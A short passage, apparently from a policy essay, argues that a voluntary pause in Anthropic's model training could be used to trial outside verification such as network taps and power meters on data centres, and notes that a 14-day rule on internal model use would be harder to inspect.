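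A voluntary pause would also be a good time to test verification. Outsiders currently have only Anthropic's word that the training has not begun. A company that wants to be believed has little reason to cheat, so it could let engineers try network taps and power meters on its data centres during the delay and publish what they missed. The 14-day rule would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to find out what staff and AI agents were using a new model for. Any treaty limiting automated AI research would face the same problem on a much larger scale, and it would be easier to start working on it with a company that has volunteered for the rule.
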